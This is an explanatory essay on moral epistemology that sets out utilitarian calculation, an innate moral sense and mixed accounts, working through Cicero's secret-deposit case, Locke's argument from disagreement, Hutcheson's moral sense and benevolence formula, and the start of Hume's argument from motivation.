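# Does moral knowledge come from reasoning about consequences, from an innate moral sense, or from both?

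## The question and the three answers

Moral epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies how people know right from wrong, and whether they know it at all. Almost everyone is sure that torturing a stranger for fun is wrong, and nobody became sure of it by measuring anything. In the early eighteenth century, British writers began a long argument over where such confidence comes from. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), asked whether people reach their moral knowledge by reasoning step by step from evidence or feel it at once through something like an inner sense.

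Richmond Campbell, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology*, takes moral knowledge to be roughly a true moral belief that the believer has good grounds for. Some philosophers deny that there is any moral knowledge, because they think a moral judgement expresses an attitude, much as a cheer or a groan does, and attitudes are neither true nor false. They can still ask which attitudes a person is justified in having, so most of the dispute can be restated in their terms.

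There have been three competing answers to this question. One is that people learn what is right by working out which acts promote happiness. In this method, called utilitarian calculation, a person estimates the happiness and suffering an act will produce for everyone it affects, adds them up, and compares the total with the totals for the alternatives. The person doing the calculation counts the same as everyone else.

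The rival answer is that human beings have a moral sense, a capacity to feel approval or disapproval of characters and actions without first reasoning about advantage. Its defenders hold that this capacity is part of human nature. Francis Hutcheson, who gave the theory its best-known early form, thought that benevolence is what this sense approves of.

A mixed account is any view on which moral knowledge needs both an unreasoned response and reasoning about consequences. Hume eventually adopted one, holding that we use reason to find out what is useful and approve of it through feeling.

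Hume reached his answer partly because he found good arguments on both sides. In favour of reasoning, people argue about justice all the time, in a way that nobody argues about whether a face is beautiful. A prisoner on trial tries to disprove the facts and, if that fails, to show that what he did was lawful. The court settles the facts by reasoning, so it would be odd if it needed another faculty to decide whether the act was lawful. On the other side, reasoning only establishes truths, and a person can accept any number of truths without caring about them. Moral judgements move people to act, and Hume thought that only some feeling could explain that.

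### Origin, warrant and standard

Much of the confusion in this dispute comes from treating three questions as one. The question of origin is how someone comes to make a moral judgement. The question of warrant is what entitles that person to trust it. The question of the standard is what makes an act right or wrong. Adam Smith separated the standard from the origin in *Of the Questions which ought to be examined*, a section of his *Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He asked what virtue consists in (the standard) and what power of the mind leads people to prefer it (the origin). Virtue might consist in benevolence, in acting suitably to one's relations with other people, or in the prudent pursuit of one's own happiness. The power that leads people to prefer it might be self-love, reason, a moral sense or some form of sympathy. A complete theory needs an answer to both questions, and answering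 one leaves the other open.

The origin of a moral feeling does not show whether the feeling is right. A girl whose parents scold her as angrily for writing with her left hand as for lying may grow up feeling guilty about both. The two feelings have the same history, but she is right to trust only her guilt about lying, and the history does not explain why lying is wrong. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill wrote that early impressions, backed by reward and punishment, could give almost any absurd or harmful rule the full authority of conscience.

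Warrant is also a separate question from what makes acts right and from whether conscience is innate. A farmer whose bad knee has ached before rain for thirty years has a decent reason to expect rain when it aches, and that reason has nothing to do with what makes it rain. Someone might likewise have good reason to trust her conscience because of its record, even if what makes acts right is something else, such as their effect on human happiness. That record also doesn't show whether she was born with her conscience or learned it.

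The standard that makes acts right may differ from the way people recognise right acts. Food is good for a toddler because of what it does for his body, but he chooses it by taste. Similarly, happiness could be what makes acts right even if people recognise right acts by feeling and never calculate consequences. Whether those feelings deserve trust would be a separate question, as it is with a toddler's taste for sweets. Mill defined utilitarianism as the view that actions are right in proportion as they tend to promote happiness. That is a claim about the standard, and one can accept it while thinking that calculation is a bad way to make most decisions.

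The origin of a moral belief can affect whether it is warranted. Campbell sets out an argument that human morals are Darwinian adaptations, that adaptations serve survival and reproduction, and that moral judgements therefore have no connection with moral truth. But the argument depends on a further premise, that a process which favours survival would not also lead people towards true moral beliefs. A defender of moral knowledge can attack that premise without disputing the biology.

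### The case of the deposit

In *De Finibus* (45 BC), the Roman statesman Cicero told a story about Sextus Peducaeus. A wealthy knight, Gaius Plotius, had asked Peducaeus to pass his estate to his widow. When Plotius died, no one else knew of the request, not even the widow. Peducaeus went to her of his own accord, told her what her husband had wanted and handed over the inheritance.

Cicero used the story against the followers of Epicurus, who referred everything to their own pleasure or advantage. He borrowed a companion case from the Greek sceptic Carneades. In it, you know that a snake is hiding where someone is about to sit down, and you stand to gain by his death. You would be wicked to keep quiet, though nobody could ever convict you. Both cases remove the selfish reasons for decent conduct, but they don't challenge the different theory that right acts serve *everyone's* happiness.

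Suppose a man is holding money that a friend left with him to give to the friend's daughter. The friend has died, there is no written record or witness, and the daughter has never heard of the money. What does the man know about what he should do, and how does he know it?

If he is a calculator, he knows that one course will produce more happiness than the other, and he knows it by estimating. Let *D* be the happiness the daughter would get from the money, *H* the happiness the holder would get by keeping it, and *T* the harm that keeping it would do to people's willingness to trust each other. He should hand it over if

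*D* + *T* > *H*.

In ordinary cases *T* is a large part of the sum. Here nobody will ever find out, so *T* is close to zero and the result depends entirely on who needs the money more. If the daughter is rich and the holder has hungry children, the sum favours keeping it.

A utilitarian can accept that result. Mill offers two ways to resist it, although he was not writing about deposits. First, he thought that an intelligent person who abstains from an act that might do good on one occasion should recognise that such acts would do harm if people practised them generally. Second, in discussing lying, he said that a sensitive feeling about truthfulness is among the most useful things a person can cultivate, and that a lie of convenience weakens it. On this account the holder need not calculate the consequences himself. Mill compared moral rules to the Nautical Almanac, whose astronomical tables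 sailors take to sea already calculated. Mankind has had its whole history to learn what theft and murder do to human happiness, and the holder inherits that knowledge. It is an empirical generalisation, a bit like knowing that a certain plant is poisonous.

But the holder's case looks like an exception to the generalisation, because keeping this money secretly will not cause anyone else to keep theirs. If he must return it even when he can see that keeping it would do more good, a rule has overridden the calculation of consequences, and the calculator must explain why it should. The best explanation is probably that the holder judges the consequences poorly because he wants the money. Mill's opponents made this an objection to utilitarianism, arguing that a utilitarian under temptation will always find some utility in breaking the rule. Mill replied that every moral creed that allows for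 conflicting considerations gives people the same opportunity to cheat their consciences.

Now suppose the holder relies on a moral sense. He feels disapproval as soon as he pictures himself keeping the money, and that is how he knows it would be treacherous. He still needs the facts, because his feeling would change if he learned that his friend had stolen the money from a neighbour. But he doesn't need to estimate anyone's happiness, which explains rather well why the secrecy makes no difference to him.

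The difficulty arises when a different man holds the money, one who grew up believing that a man's own family comes before everything. He imagines keeping the money for his children and feels warm approval. Someone who believes in a moral sense needs a way to say that this man's moral sense has gone wrong. Pointing to the harm he does would work, but that means using reasoning about consequences to judge the feeling, which makes the theory a mixed one.

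On a mixed account, the holder relies on both reasoning and feeling. In Hume's version, he learns by reasoning that returning deposits lets people rely on one another, and a feeling for other people's happiness makes him favour returning them. In another version, he judges first by feeling and then checks that judgment by reasoning. Suppose the daughter has told him that she would use any money she got to have her husband killed. He still feels that he should keep his promise, but thinking about the result stops him. A mixed account seems closer to how people deliberate than either pure answer, but it is hardly an answer unless it also explains whether feeling or reasoning prevails when they conflict, and why.

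Another way of reasoning about the deposit does not obviously fit any of the three answers. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant, who used the example himself, asked whether a rule of action could serve as a law for everyone. If everybody kept any deposit that nobody could prove had been made, nobody would leave money with anyone, and there would be no deposits. Kant thought this showed that the rule destroys itself, which is a different objection from saying that it has bad results. Mill replied that Kant's derivations in general show only that nobody would choose the consequences of everyone's adopting the rule. If Mill is right, Kant was reasoning about consequences without admitting it. If Mill is wrong, some moral reasoning does not appeal to happiness, and the choice between calculation and a moral sense leaves it out.

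An intuition is a moral judgement that someone accepts without inferring it from another judgement. Theorists disagree about whether feeling or understanding produces intuitions, but on either view, someone who just sees that he must return the money he is holding has had one.

### Two distinctions that cross

Whether a moral capacity is innate is a separate question from whether it responds to consequences or to kinds of act, such as betrayal or killing. A capacity is innate if people have it because of how humans are built, even if it appears after birth, as second teeth do. It is acquired if they get it from teaching or experience. An innate capacity could therefore respond to consequences, though people often assume that an innate morality would consist of fixed rules and that judging by consequences must be learned. Mill believed that moral feelings are acquired, but he saw no reason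 why an innate one, if there were any, should not be a regard for the pleasures and pains of others. The two distinctions give four possible views.

| | Responds to consequences | Responds to kinds of act |
|---|---|---|
| **Innate** | Human nature disposes people to care about others' happiness and suffering, and to approve whatever helps. | Human nature disposes people to condemn certain acts, such as betrayal, whatever comes of them. |
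| **Acquired** | People learn from experience which acts help and harm, and come to judge acts by their results. | People learn their society's rules, and come to feel that breaking them is wrong in itself. |

All four views can explain a man who returns the deposit. He may have been born with a concern for people like the daughter, or with a horror of betraying a friend. He may have learned from experience what happens to people who cannot trust each other. Or his mother may have taught him never to keep what isn't his.

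Changing the details of the case helps with one of the distinctions. If the daughter were so rich that she would never notice the money, a holder who still felt just as bound would be responding to the kind of act, while one whose sense of duty faded would have been thinking about the good it would do. This test doesn't show whether either response is innate. That question requires different evidence, such as evidence about very young children or people who grew up under quite different teaching.

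Why people have a moral capacity is also a different question from what that capacity responds to, though the two are easy to confuse. Natural selection may have given humans a horror of betrayal because groups with that horror did better, or parents may teach honesty because it is useful, without ever mentioning the reason. In either case, the person reacts to the betrayal or the lie, and the useful consequences explain why the person has the feeling.

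### Why agreement matters

Cicero took it for granted that his opponents would return the money, and thought that even Epicurus might have. Writers on all sides of the dispute appeal to judgements like this one, which they expect nearly everyone to share, and count them as evidence for their own view.

When people with very different upbringings share a moral judgement, a believer in a moral sense naturally explains it by their common human nature. Hume thought it probable that nature had made the inner feeling behind moral verdicts universal in the species, and he observed that every language has one set of words for praise and another for blame. A utilitarian explains the same agreement by common experience, since people everywhere have had to live together and have found out what lying and theft do. Mill attributed whatever steadiness moral beliefs have mainly to the unrecognised influence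 of happiness as a standard. Defenders of mixed accounts can use both explanations. Mill also noticed that his own school and its opponents accepted largely the same moral laws but disagreed about the evidence for them, so agreement on the laws does not show which school is right.

The extent of moral agreement is disputed. Campbell reports considerable evidence that people everywhere endorse a few core values, including benevolence, fairness and loyalty. He also cites the philosopher Peter Singer's case in which you can save a toddler from drowning in a shallow pond, but doing so would ruin your new suit. He says that people in all cultures agree about what to do. An innate moral sense would explain that agreement, and so would a simple comparison of the consequences. People agree less when the values conflict, as when the toddler belongs to a tribe that the rescuer's own people despise.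 Some philosophers conclude from such disagreements that there are no moral truths to know. Others attribute many of the disagreements to bias or to disputes about non-moral facts.

Cases where the answers make different predictions are more informative than the pond case, especially those where the most useful act is of a kind that people condemn. Even in those cases, agreement is mainly evidence about where people's moral judgments come from. People can share a mistake, so it takes a further argument to show that they are right.

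## Locke and Hutcheson, 1690–1728: a moral sense that approves benevolence

Many seventeenth-century writers believed that God had written the main rules of conduct on every mind, and they took people's agreement about those rules as proof. The English philosopher John Locke attacked this belief in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), where he argued that all our ideas come from experience. He discussed morality in Book I, chapter 3. Hutcheson, writing thirty-five years later, accepted so much of Locke's argument that he had to explain how people could have a natural moral sense without innate moral knowledge.

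### Locke's argument from disagreement

Locke reasoned that everyone would accept a moral rule if it were innate, and he could find no rule that everyone accepted. He appealed to anyone who knew a little history or had "looked abroad beyond the smoke of their own chimneys". Keeping agreements was the likeliest candidate for an innate rule, since even thieves keep them with one another. But a highwayman who divides the loot fairly with his partner will rob or kill the next honest man he meets. Locke concluded that thieves keep their agreements only as a rule of convenience, because no gang could hold together otherwise.

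The rest of Locke's evidence came from history and travel books. Whole nations, some of them highly civilised, had left unwanted babies in the fields to die and had felt no more scruple about it than about conceiving them. In other places people killed their parents without remorse once the parents reached a certain age. Locke granted that individuals may break a rule they accept, usually in secret, but he argued that a whole nation would not openly renounce a rule that all its members knew for certain to be a law.

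*A Guide To Locke's Essay* pairs Locke's argument from this open, remorseless rejection of moral rules with another, that people can always ask for the reason behind a rule. In Locke's example, they ask why we should keep our word. A Christian will say that God requires it, a follower of Thomas Hobbes that the state will punish you if you don't, and an ancient philosopher that breaking it is beneath the dignity of a man. Nobody asks why a thing cannot both be and not be, and Locke thought that an innate moral rule would need equally little support.

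Locke also explained why people agree about morality to the extent that they do. In his view, God had tied virtue to public happiness so closely that each of us gains when other people behave well. Even a swindler has a reason to praise honesty, since he would rather deal with honest people. A rule may therefore win approval nearly everywhere because it is useful, even if no one is born knowing it.

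Locke takes disagreement about a moral rule as evidence that it is not innate, and he can explain agreement by saying that people have noticed the rule's usefulness. To answer him, a believer in innate morality has to identify a moral response that people share and that their own advantage does not explain. The believer also has to explain why people with the same innate equipment disagree so much.

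Locke held that people could discover moral laws by reasoning, though this took effort that many never made. He accepted that everyone naturally desires happiness and shuns misery, but he counted these as appetites, not knowledge. He thought people feel certain of their own moral code because they took in opinions from nurses and parents too early to remember doing so, and as adults they mistake those opinions for innate knowledge.

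### What self-interest does not explain

Hutcheson wrote *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725) partly to defend the Earl of Shaftesbury, who had already written of a natural sense of right and wrong, and partly to answer the satirist Bernard Mandeville. Mandeville had claimed that people do not naturally admire public spirit, and that cunning rulers had created this admiration with statues and speeches because self-sacrificing citizens were easy to use.

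Hutcheson first argues by comparing a fertile field with a generous friend. Both may do you a great deal of good. If approving of something were only noticing that it benefits you, you would feel much the same about both, but nobody does. The same is true of injuries. A falling roof beam may hurt you as much as a neighbour's attack, and a storm may cost you as much as a cheating trustee, but only the neighbour and the trustee make you indignant.

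Hutcheson next considered people who can do us no good. We admire a generous act in a distant country or a past age as soon as we hear of it, whereas the mountains of Peru don't interest us unless we have money in the Spanish trade. He denied that we admire such acts because we imagine ourselves living at the time and approve of whoever would have helped us. If that were the reason, we could just as easily imagine ourselves on the winning side and love the successful traitor. Readers of the *Aeneid* do not admire Sinon, who tricked the Trojans into taking in the wooden horse, though he would have been very useful to any Greek.

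His best case comes from recent history. Some skilled craftsmen, persecuted at home, had fled to Britain and taught manufacturing skills that supported millions of the poor and made almost everyone richer. Abroad, resolute magistrates (he evidently meant the Dutch) had fought a long war against a tyrant and founded a republic that became Britain's rival in trade. The craftsmen had plainly benefited the British more, yet the British had forgotten them and revered the magistrates, who had cost them money.

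You can pay a man to cheat an orphan, but no sum will make him approve of cheating orphans. Hutcheson compared this to medicine, which a patient will take on his doctor's advice without liking the taste any better. Mandeville's rulers would have faced the same difficulty, because praise can lead people to imitate a hero only if they already see something admirable in him. A statue of the hero would mean nothing to people who valued only their own advantage.

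These cases rely on the reader's own reactions, as Hutcheson openly acknowledged. I don't think this weakens them much against Mandeville, since a theory of why people approve has to fit what they feel when they approve. The cases show that approving an act is different from expecting to gain by it. Against Locke, Hutcheson needs a shared response that private advantage does not explain, and the cases give him that. He also needs the response to be innate, which they do not show, because a child brought up to admire patriots might also admire foreign ones.

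Hutcheson had two arguments that the moral sense is innate. One was that reason is too slow and too weak to have produced our moral judgments. Very few people could follow the long deductions needed to show that honesty is advantageous or that cruelty does harm on the whole, yet everyone abhors cruelty almost at first sight. He thought God gave us quick moral feelings for the same reason he gave us hunger and pain, since we would look after our bodies badly if we had to reason out when to eat. This is a good argument against the view that each person calculates afresh, but a weaker one for innateness, because practised readers also recognise words at a glance, though everyone has to learn to read.

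Hutcheson's other argument used one of Locke's own principles against him. Locke had held that the mind cannot invent a simple idea, such as yellow, and has to receive it through some sense. Hutcheson claimed that moral approval is also a simple idea. Custom and teaching can persuade us that an act is more dangerous or more profitable than it looks, but they cannot give us a new simple idea, any more than lessons could give a blind man the idea of yellow. He concluded that we must receive the idea of approval through a sense. The argument depends on approval being simple. Later critics argued that it is a compound, which teaching could have built up in childhood out of gratitude, fear and the pleasure of praise.

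### A sense without innate ideas

Hutcheson defined a sense in his second book, *An Essay on the Nature and Conduct of the Passions and Affections* (dated to 1728 in Garrett 2002, *Hutcheson and the Passions*). A sense is any "Determination of our Minds to receive Ideas independently on our Will", through which we also feel pleasure or pain (quoted in *Francis Hutcheson*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Sight fits this definition because you cannot help seeing the colour in front of you when your eyes are open. The moral sense also fits, because you cannot choose to be pleased by treachery.

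Because Hutcheson defined a sense so broadly, he recognised several besides the five external senses and the moral sense. These were a sense of beauty and harmony, a "publick sense" by which the happiness of others pleases us, a sense of honour by which their good opinion pleases us, and a sense of dignity. The external senses give us simple things such as colours and tastes. The internal ones, including the moral sense, respond to what we have already perceived or understood. A listener has to hear the notes before he can enjoy the harmony, and a spectator has to understand what someone did, and why, before he can approve of it. The public sense and the moral sense are easy to confuse. The public sense makes you glad that a sick neighbour has recovered, while the moral sense makes you admire the woman who sat up with him.

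Calling all these capacities senses explains rather little, since almost any reaction that we cannot help would qualify. But Hutcheson could use the word to answer Locke. He insisted that a moral sense involves no innate ideas, knowledge or rules. We do not say that a newborn baby has the idea of red just because it has eyes. Similarly, people may have a natural capacity to approve of kindness but no moral opinions until they see or hear of someone being kind. Hutcheson conceded that the great diversity of moral principles is "a good Argument against innate Ideas", but denied that it is evidence against a moral sense.

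Locke could have accepted much of this. He never denied that people have natural capacities, and he complained that his opponents promised innate truths but, when pressed, fell back on innate capacities. Hutcheson added that anyone who has a moral sense will approve of benevolence and dislike cruelty. That is a substantial claim about human nature, and facts about human beings could show it to be wrong.

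Hutcheson's answer also exposed him to an objection that Locke had not raised. In 1728 John Balguy, an English clergyman, complained that Hutcheson had made virtue arbitrary. He argued that if kindness is good because people have an instinct to approve of it, God could have given them the opposite instinct, and then cruelty would have been good. In the terms used earlier, Balguy was asking whether the moral sense is only the origin of our moral judgements or also the standard that makes them right.

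Hutcheson's texts support two readings of what makes an act good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes passages in which calling an act good seems to mean that it causes a certain feeling in observers. But in a later work, *A System of Moral Philosophy*, Hutcheson wrote that we take pleasure in a beautiful object because it was already beautiful, and that the same is true of virtue. On the second reading, the moral sense detects goodness that exists before anyone feels anything, so Balguy's objection does not apply. On the first, Hutcheson could reply that a benevolent God would never have made people who enjoy cruelty. But that reply is circular, because it relies on our approval of benevolence to justify trusting God, and then on God to justify trusting that approval. It may reassure someone who already trusts the moral sense, but it doesn't answer Balguy's question of why anyone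 should trust it.

### From benevolence to calculation

Hutcheson thought that the moral sense leads people to approve of benevolence, meaning a desire for other people's happiness, and does not give them specific rules against theft or lying. He claimed that whenever people admire an action, they see benevolence behind it. In his view, a very useful act loses its moral beauty once we learn that it was not kindly meant, and a failed attempt to help can be as admirable as a successful one.

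Approving of benevolence leads to calculating consequences. We approve of a person for wanting others to be happy, and we approve more when the wish takes in more people, so concern for a whole country seems finer than concern for one's own family. The best disposition is therefore a wish for the happiness of everyone one can affect. A person with that disposition who had to choose between two acts would want to know how much happiness each would bring, and to how many people. So Hutcheson wrote, "that Action is best, which procures the greatest Happiness for the greatest Numbers", and the worst act is the one that causes the greatest misery for the greatest numbers.

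This is among the earliest statements in English of what became the utilitarian slogan. Hutcheson's modern editor, Wolfgang Leidhold, credits the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz with using the formula first, in remarks on a thesis published in 1699.

Hutcheson's rule multiplies the quantity of happiness by the number of people who enjoy it. An act that gives 5 units of happiness to each of 20 people scores 100 and beats one that gives 30 units to each of 3 people, which scores 90. When an act does both good and harm, we have to weigh one against the other. Hutcheson warned against only counting the people affected, because a trivial benefit to many may not make up for an immense harm to a few. He also allowed that the "Dignity, or moral Importance" of some people could make up for small numbers. He probably meant, at least in part, that some people are in a position to help many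 others, so their importance comes from the happiness they can bring about.

Hutcheson's list of relevant consequences includes what other people will foolishly do because of your act, so an otherwise harmless act may be wrong if you can foresee that it will set a bad precedent. This also explains why laws forbid whole classes of action even when a few instances would do good. If lawmakers cannot clearly mark out the harmless cases, and people would make too many mistakes in judging for themselves, a complete ban does less harm than a general permission. Hutcheson thought a citizen should normally obey such a law, but he saw nothing criminal in breaking it and accepting the penalty in a very important case where disobedience would do less harm.

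Hutcheson therefore gives reasoning a large part in moral knowledge, although he is known as a pure moral-sense theorist. Our nature gives us the end, other people's happiness, and makes us approve of anyone who pursues it. We have to find the means by reasoning, and he defined reason as "that Sagacity we have in prosecuting any End". He observed that the same is true of selfish people, since nobody reasons his way into wanting his own happiness. This is a mixed account by the definition given earlier. Feeling and calculation have different roles in it, so they cannot easily conflict.

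This account has trouble with the case of the secret deposit when the holder's children need the money more than the friend's daughter does. Hutcheson can say that a man who keeps the money shows too little gratitude to his friend, or that his love for his children is a narrow affection and earns him little credit. But if keeping it would produce more happiness, a man of perfect, universal benevolence would keep it, and by Hutcheson's account we ought to approve of him. Most people probably don't, and Joseph Butler soon objected that we condemn treachery regardless of its effect on happiness.

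### The shopkeeper and the prince

Choosing the best act is one problem, and judging how good a person is who did it is another. For the second problem Hutcheson offered algebra. Let *M* be the amount of public good that someone produces (he called it the "moment" of good), *B* the person's benevolence and *A* his ability. Then

*M* = *B* × *A*

and so, dividing by ability,

*B* = *M* / *A*.

In other words, people do good in proportion to both how much they care and how much they are able to do. If we know what someone achieved and what he was able to do, we can infer how much he cared. No one can do more good than his ability allows, so *B* reaches its highest value, 1, when someone does all the good in his power.

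Hutcheson gave no figures, but suppose a prince could do 10,000 units of good and does 4,000. His benevolence is 4,000 / 10,000, or 0.4. A shopkeeper could do 50 units, by advising his friends, feeding a few poor neighbours and calming quarrels, and he does 45. His benevolence is 45 / 50, or 0.9. By Hutcheson's measure, the shopkeeper is more than twice as virtuous as the prince, even though the prince has done nearly ninety times as much good.

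Self-interest can strengthen or oppose the motive to do good, so the calculation must include its effect, *I*. When people stand to gain from a good act, we subtract the good they did only because of that gain, so *B* = (*M* − *I*) / *A*. When they act against their own interest, we add the advantage they gave up, so *B* = (*M* + *I*) / *A*. If the prince did 1,000 of his 4,000 units only because he would collect tolls on a new canal, his score falls to 0.3. If the shopkeeper passed up profits worth 3 units to help his neighbours, his score rises to 0.96. An advantage that the prince never thought of, or that did not affect what he did, leaves his score unchanged.

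Hutcheson's formula implies that no poverty or bad luck can shut anyone out from the highest virtue, a result he called "the most joyful imaginable". He also found in the formula a further argument for the moral sense. If we valued people only for what they do for us, we would not care how much ability they had. Nobody likes a barren, rocky farm any better for hearing that it yields as much as it can. But we think far more of a poor man's tiny service to us when we learn that it was all he could do. This contrast is better support than the algebra for the claim that we judge people by their intentions.

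The formula can't be used to measure anything, because happiness, ability and benevolence have no agreed units, and we usually estimate what a man was able to do partly from what he did. It is useful for separating our judgment of an act from our judgment of the person who did it. Building the canal may be a better act than anything the shopkeeper ever did, even though the shopkeeper is the better man. Later in the century, Jeremy Bentham applied his own calculus to acts and rejected the moral sense.

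Hutcheson removed the equations from the fourth edition (1738), explaining in the preface that on second thoughts they had seemed useless and that some readers had disliked them. He kept the verbal statements of the propositions and the sentence about the greatest happiness.

### Why moral codes differ

Hutcheson answered Locke's list of atrocities in the fourth section of his treatise on virtue. As evidence that everybody shares the same moral sense, he pointed to the way people argue. Someone defending an act says that it hurt nobody or did more good than harm, while someone attacking it says that it injured others or showed contempt for them. People are ashamed to cite their own benefit as proof that an act was just. Even when people of his day quarrelled over whether subjects may resist a bad king, he said, sensible people on both sides argued about whether rebellion or submission would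 cause more suffering.

If everyone approves of benevolence, something else must explain why moral codes differ, and Hutcheson named three causes. People have different ideas of what happiness is and how to bring it about, they confine their benevolence to a narrow group, and they hold false beliefs about what God commands.

Different ideas of happiness explain why Spartan law left boys unpunished for stealing if they did it skilfully. The Spartans despised wealth, so security of property meant little to them, and they wanted tough, resourceful young men for the city. They saw a clever theft as good training. Similarly, a brave people that prizes liberty will admire an uprising that a timid people that fears civil war above all will condemn, though both approve of what they think will do good.

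Hutcheson treated the killing of the old the same way. When people do it in a rage, this shows only that anger can overpower kindness. If a whole nation openly defends the practice, he thought, it must be because death seems kinder than infirmity or capture by enemies, or because the young and strong cannot carry the burden. He went further than he needed to and said that killing the old would be justified if it served the public good and spared them misery, just as everyone admits that sacrificing some passengers is justified when a boat is overloaded in a storm. In his view, the people who do it have a sound moral sense but are wrong about the facts.

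Hutcheson also thought that the travellers' reports Locke relied on gave a misleading picture. Travellers, he said, wrote about human sacrifice because it astonished readers, and passed over the ordinary affection of parents, the loyalty of friends and the hatred of treachery because readers could see these at home. Yet those readers came from nations that had known the Inquisition and the massacre of Protestants in Paris. This is a fair complaint about a biased sample, though it doesn't show that the travellers' stories were false.

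People can be kind at home and cruel to outsiders because their benevolence is narrow. If you believe that some group is worthless or bent on destroying everyone you care about, concern for everyone else will lead you to crush it. Hutcheson used this to explain how Greeks and Romans could approve of enslaving the people they called barbarians, and why religious sects persecute each other with a clear conscience. Similarly, the man who feels warm approval as he imagines keeping a dead friend's money for his own family approves of kindness like anyone else, but extends his own to too few people.

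Hutcheson returned to Locke's thieves. If we spent time among robbers, he wrote, we would find that they see themselves as brave, generous and loyal, and see honest tradesmen as mean, selfish and undeserving of their money. He took the robbers' fair division of the loot as evidence of a moral sense within the gang, while Locke had explained it by convenience. Fair sharing alone fits both accounts, and neither man seems to have questioned actual robbers. It would help to know whether a thief still feels bound to his partner when he could safely cheat him, as in the case of the deposit that nobody knows about.

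False beliefs about God explain much of the rest. People who think God made them and has been good to them feel they owe him obedience. If they also believe he wants heretics burned, they will burn heretics out of something like gratitude. Hutcheson thought such atrocities were more evidence for the moral sense than against it, since the persecutor thinks he is doing right.

### Could any practice count against him?

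If any practice that people approve of must have looked benevolent to them, then no list of practices could refute the theory. Hutcheson saw the need to say what evidence would. To prove that people have no moral sense, he said, we would have to find cruel and malicious acts that people commit and approve of in others, when nobody gains by them or thinks he does. We would have to find a country where torture and cold-blooded murder raise no dislike in bystanders with nothing at stake, or people who think no better of the kind and faithful than of the treacherous. He doubted that anyone was indifferent to every action that did not affect his own concerns.

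So the claim can fail, but the test is very easy to pass. It distinguishes Hutcheson's view from the view that people care only about themselves, but not from the view that people everywhere learn to dislike pointless cruelty. Nor does it test the stronger part of his theory, that benevolence is the *only* thing people approve of. People could dislike cruelty as much as he says they do and still approve of courage, purity or just punishment for its own sake.

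The stronger claim needs evidence of what people believe that is independent of what they approve of. Discussing a nation that kills its old people, Hutcheson carelessly wrote that the practice is "certainly" defended under some appearance of benevolence, which is what he had to show. But he also suggested a better method, reading the preambles of laws we think unjust to see what reasons their makers gave. Lawmakers may lie about their reasons, but their lies are still some evidence of what the public approves of, because they choose ones they expect the public to find creditable.

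A stricter test would be to change the belief and see whether the approval changes too. Each of his explanations implies that it would, but he spelled out this prediction only for incest.

| Practice or attitude | Belief that Hutcheson thought lay behind it | What should happen without the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Spartans tolerate skilful theft | Hardy young men matter more than secure property | Spartans who come to value wealth start to condemn theft |
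| A people kills its old | Death spares the old something worse, or the young cannot support them | Approval fades once food is plentiful and enemies are gone |
| Greeks and Romans enslave foreigners | Foreigners are worthless or dangerous | Masters who come to respect foreigners grow uneasy about slavery |
| Christians abhor incest | God forbids it and will punish it | People who see no divine ban and no obvious harm think it innocent |

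The horror of incest gave Hutcheson the most trouble, and he called it one of the strongest objections to his view. Christians of his time felt as much horror at incest as at murder, including many who had never thought about whether it did any harm. Yet the Greeks had honoured marriages between half-siblings, and the Persian Magi had married their mothers. The objection is that a feeling that varies this much seems to come from custom, and if custom can produce so strong a horror, it might produce all our moral feelings.

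Hutcheson replied that where people hate incest, they think it offends God, so that anyone who commits it is ungrateful to God and also exposes a close relative to punishment. This explains the hatred in terms of benevolence, but it assumes a line of thought that many people horrified by incest have plainly never had. He seems to have recognized this problem, because he added that people may also take an act to be wrong on trust, supposing that others can see its harm, or that upbringing may have joined certain ideas in their minds and so produced "an abhorrence without Reason".

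That addition makes Hutcheson's account of condemnation very hard to refute, because he can attribute condemnation of acts believed harmful to the moral sense and condemnation of acts believed harmless to education. He still held that education could not turn people against an act as *wrong*, rather than merely disadvantageous, unless they already had a moral sense. But this depends on his claim that moral approval is a simple idea that no teaching could supply, and the facts about incest do not support that claim.

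Hutcheson's last piece of evidence was that children, as soon as they understand stories, side passionately with the kind characters and detest the cruel and treacherous ones, though nobody has yet taught them about God, laws or the public good. This is better evidence than anything about Sparta, because children have had little time to learn. But a child who can follow a story has already had two or three years of smiles and scoldings, and storytellers usually show which character they prefer.

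If Hutcheson is right, the agreement he has found is real but limited. The Spartan and the Londoner both approve of what they think is kind, but they still disagree about whether to flog a boy for stealing. If they disagree about the facts, they can settle the matter by looking at consequences, which is how Hutcheson thought people settle moral disputes. Narrow benevolence is harder to correct. A slaveholder who thinks foreigners are stupid or savage may give up that belief when he knows them better. But one who has no false beliefs about them, and simply cares less about them than about his own people, has made no factual mistake to correct. Hutcheson can only tell him that people admire a wider benevolence more, and hope that he shares their admiration.

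## Hume, 1739–1751: reason finds what is useful, feeling approves it

Hume published *A Treatise of Human Nature* in 1739 and 1740. Its third and last book is about morals. The *Treatise* sold badly, and in 1751 he published a rewritten version of that book as the *Enquiry*, which he considered his best work. He agreed with Hutcheson that people tell right from wrong by feeling. But Hutcheson had treated moral approval as something simple that God built into us, and Hume tried to explain it. His explanation makes much of morality depend on things people have to learn or invent.

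### The argument from motivation

Hume's opponents were rationalists, who held that reason alone can discover right and wrong. In their view acts fit or fail to fit their circumstances, and any rational being, God included, can perceive this much as it perceives a truth of geometry. Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, began his reply with an argument about what moves people to act:

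1. Moral judgements influence what people feel and do.
2. Reason alone never influences what people feel or do.
3. So moral judgements do not come from reason alone.

The first premise rests on common experience. People keep appointments they would rather miss because they think they ought to, and nobody would bother to teach morality if it made no difference to behaviour.

For the second premise, Hume argued that reason discovers truth and falsehood, and that only something that represents the world, such as a belief, can be true or false. Passions and actions don't represent anything, so reason cannot contradict them. Reasoning affects conduct in only two ways, by telling us that something we would want or fear exists, and by showing us how to get it or avoid it. Hume imagined wrongly thinking a distant fruit delicious and then choosing the wrong means of reaching it. He would have reasoned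 wrongly in both ways, but nobody would think him wicked.

Hume also rejected a recent writer's claim that wickedness consists in causing false beliefs in other people. On that theory, a burglar does nothing wrong if he is so quiet that nobody notices him.

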